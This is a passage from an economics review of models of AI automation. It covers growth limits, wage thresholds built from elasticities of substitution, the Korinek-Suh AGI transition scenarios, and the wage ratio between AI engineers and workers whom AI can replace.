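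Land and other natural resources could slow growth. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to these resources below 5 percent. If the share stays at 5 percent and machines can replace all labor, long-run growth equals TFP growth divided by 0.05. With TFP growth of 1 percent a year, long-run growth would rise from about 1.5 percent to 20 percent a year. In this case, income shares determine how much growth rises, but only if land's share stays constant. If land is a gross complement to everything else, its share rises toward 100 percent and growth eventually stalls.

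Other forecasts of size need quantities that no elasticity can supply. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI system equivalent to one worker costs less than

$150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7).

At a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000, which is also their rough estimate of the cost. If the cost were $50,000, the economy would have to save 46 percent of its income.

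### When more AI raises wages

Acemoglu (2024) sets out the standard result that more capital always raises wages in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, provided firms do not change their techniques. That result treats all capital as one input. If AI competes with workers while the stock of buildings and other machines stays fixed, wages can fall.

Let AI labor M and human labor H form a bundle B, with an elasticity of σ between them. The bundle works with physical capital K, with an elasticity of σ_o between the two. Physical capital earns a share s_K of income. Suppose more AI makes the bundle 1 percent larger, while K and H stay fixed. The wage is the worker's marginal contribution to the bundle multiplied by the bundle's marginal product, and both change:

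- The worker's contribution is proportional to (B/H)^(1/σ), so it rises by 1/σ percent.
- The bundle's marginal product is proportional to (Y/B)^(1/σ_o). Output rises by only 1 − s_K percent, so this marginal product falls by s_K/σ_o percent.

The wage therefore changes by

1/σ − s_K/σ_o percent,

and more AI raises wages if σ is below σ_o/s_K. Every term is an elasticity or an income share, so the condition holds in any units.

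Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, derives the special case where σ_o is one. With a capital share of 0.33, the threshold is about 3. Yango sets σ at 2 and concludes that AI raises wages, arguing that the threshold is well above published estimates of 0.4 to 1.3. But those estimates measure substitution between capital and labor in general, so they are better evidence on σ_o than on σ. If σ_o is 0.5, the threshold falls to 1.5, and AI lowers wages at Yango's σ of 2.

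The table shows the percentage change in wages when AI makes the bundle 1 percent larger, with s_K at 0.33.

| σ_o | Threshold for σ | Wage change, σ = 1 | Wage change, σ = 2 | Wage change, σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.60 | −0.85 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.34 | −0.16 | −0.41 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | +0.53 | +0.03 | −0.22 |
| 1 | 3.0 | +0.67 | +0.17 | −0.08 |
| 1.3 | 3.9 | +0.75 | +0.25 | 0.00 |

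The threshold for labor's share of income is lower than the threshold for wages. With σ_o at 1, more AI reduces labor's share whenever σ is above 1. If σ is between 1 and 3, wages rise, but more slowly than output. With σ_o at 0.5, the labor-share threshold is 0.75.

Both thresholds apply to small changes. If σ_o is below one, a larger bundle raises physical capital's share, which lowers the wage threshold. Suppose σ_o is 0.5, σ is 1.2 and AI initially accounts for 5 percent of spending on the bundle. Wages rise by a total of 3 percent as AI labor grows 140-fold, then fall, returning to their starting level when AI labor has grown 2,200-fold.

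### When physical capital can accumulate

A fixed stock of physical capital is a reasonable assumption for the first few years. Over a longer period, more AI raises the return on buildings and machines, so firms invest in them. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) make a similar distinction between the version of their model with fixed capital, in which automation may lower wages, and their full model, in which capital accumulates.

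Suppose AI gets cheaper and firms invest until the interest rate is back at its old level. In a competitive economy with constant returns, the cost of producing a unit of output must equal its price. If AI costs less and physical capital costs the same, wages must therefore rise, whatever the elasticities. Wages rise by roughly AI's share of income divided by labor's share, in percent, for each 1 percent fall in the cost of AI. With Luduvice and Pinheiro's shares of 1.3 and 68.4 percent, halving the cost of AI raises average wages by about 1.3 percent. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, similarly conclude that new technology raises average wages if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods.

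Land cannot accumulate, but its share of income is small. If the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is one and only capital becomes more productive, Trammell and Korinek's condition for rising wages is that land's share is less than 1/σ, where σ here is the elasticity between capital and labor. This condition has the same form as the nested threshold, with land in place of physical capital. At a land share of 5 percent, wages rise if σ is below 20.

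Capital accumulation takes time, however, and automation may outpace it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, simulates this race with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output |
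| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Annual output growth is about 2 percent in the first scenario and eventually reaches 18 percent in the two AGI scenarios. In the fourth scenario, wages recover because capital accumulates enough to make labor scarce again.

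Korinek and Suh also derive a condition for the case where some tasks always remain unautomated. It compares the rate of automation with the growth rate that capital could sustain without labor, which is 18 percent in their calibration. If machines take over more than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages eventually collapse and stagnate. Wages grow fastest when the automation rate is 9 percent. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow more slowly than output, so labor's share must fall toward zero. The paper says the share rises to one, which is apparently a misprint.

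The wage depends heavily on the speed of investment. In the paper's formulas, once machines can do 90 percent of tasks, the wage is about a third of its initial level if capital has not grown and almost ten times its initial level if capital has fully adjusted. Full adjustment requires 19 times the initial capital stock.

The size of the collapse and the 18 percent growth rate both depend on a normalization. Korinek and Suh count the entire labor force as one unit and assume that one unit of capital is equally productive at any automated task. Trammell and Korinek point out that the data do not determine this relative productivity, so the wage after full automation is arbitrary.

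Korinek and Suh's initial values imply that a machine does an automated task for 11 percent of what a worker would cost. The table shows results from recalibrating the model to other cost ratios while keeping initial capital, output and labor's share the same.

| Machine's initial cost as a percentage of a worker's | Change in wage by full automation | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | −64% | 18% |
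| 23% | −47% | 12% |
| 45% | −26% | 6% |
| 100% | 0 | 1% |

A cost ratio above 100 percent would contradict the model, because firms would not use the machines. With no other technical progress, wages after full automation therefore cannot exceed their initial level. That conclusion holds in every row, but the size of the fall varies.

### Wages of people who build AI

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find that the ratio of wages between two groups of workers depends only on the technology of the AI sector. AI can replace the first group, such as customer service staff. The second group, such as machine learning engineers, can build AI or work elsewhere. The model also has a third group, such as nurses, that neither builds AI nor competes with it.

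While firms use both AI and replaceable workers for the same job, the wage w_S of those workers must equal the price of AI. Competition makes that price equal the cost of producing AI, which depends on w_S and the engineers' wage w_C. Let a be the engineers' share of that cost. With a Cobb-Douglas technology for producing AI, the two conditions give

w_C/w_S = (AI productivity × constant)^(1/a),

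where the constant depends only on a. If engineers account for half the cost, a 1 percent rise in AI productivity widens the wage ratio by 2 percent. The number of workers in each group does not appear. Retraining customer service staff as engineers lowers engineers' wages, but it also makes AI cheaper and lowers the wages of the remaining staff in proportion.

The choice of units does not affect the result, because one unit of AI is the amount that replaces one worker. The result also does not require a Cobb-Douglas function. If AI is produced with a CES technology, the ratio of engineers' wages to replaceable workers' wages still depends only on that technology, but its size changes. Suppose the two groups start with equal wages and equal shares of AI's cost, and AI productivity then rises by half. Engineers earn 2.1 times as much as replaceable workers if the elasticity of substitution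 between the two groups in producing AI is 0.5, 2.25 times as much if it is 1, and 3 times as much if it is 2.

The result holds only during the transition, and only if AI is a perfect substitute for the first group and workers can move freely between sectors. Before firms adopt AI, and after it has replaced the first group everywhere outside the AI sector, the ratio depends on the number of workers. Market power also lowers the ratio. If an AI company adds a 20 percent markup to its costs, and engineers account for half of those costs, the ratio falls by 31 percent.

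The model's most doubtful assumption is that labor is the only input to AI. OpenAI spent several times as much on research and development compute as on salaries in 2024. If chips enter the cost of AI, the technology determines only a weighted average of engineers' wages and chip prices, both relative to replaceable workers' wages. Jackson and Kanik acknowledge that owners of scarce inputs such as chips and energy would get part of the gains. If chips are scarce, AI can make replaceable workers much cheaper to employ without raising engineers' wages much.

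### Which side of the thresholds?

These thresholds need no normalization point, but economists still have to know whether the economy is above or below them. For physical capital and labor, estimates of σ_o range from 0.3 to 1.3, which puts the wage threshold for AI between 0.9 and 3.9. For AI and human labor, there is no direct estimate of σ, and the closest analogies are inconclusive. The corrected elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers is about 4, which is above every threshold in the wage table, but its lower bound of 2 is above only some of them.

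Evidence on robots suggests that machines that do people's jobs can replace workers more easily than capital in general can. Adachi estimates a higher elasticity of substitution between robots and workers than between general capital goods and workers in US production and transportation jobs. A 10 percent fall in the cost of robots goes with a 1.2 percent fall in wages in those jobs. These estimates cover particular occupations, so they are only weak evidence about average wages.

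Most estimates of σ between capital and labor are below one, which would rule out growth from capital alone if σ stayed there. But automation can change σ abruptly. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, firms can build robots that do everything workers do. At first the robots cost more than workers, so firms build none and the economy looks exactly like a Cobb-Douglas one. Once wages have risen enough, firms start building robots, and capital and labor become perfect substitutes at the margin. No one could predict the switch from earlier data, however precise.

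Korinek and Suh's model has a similar switch. With capital fixed, the switch occurs when the fraction of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), with capital and labor measured in equally productive units. This threshold does not depend on the elasticity between tasks. Even if that elasticity is 0.2, capital and labor are perfect substitutes at the margin once automation passes the threshold.

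After the switch in Trammell and Korinek's model, wages depend on what kind of technology improves. They fall if robot productivity grows more than 1/α times as fast as TFP, where α is capital's share of income before the switch. If α is one-third, wages fall when robot productivity grows more than three times as fast as TFP.
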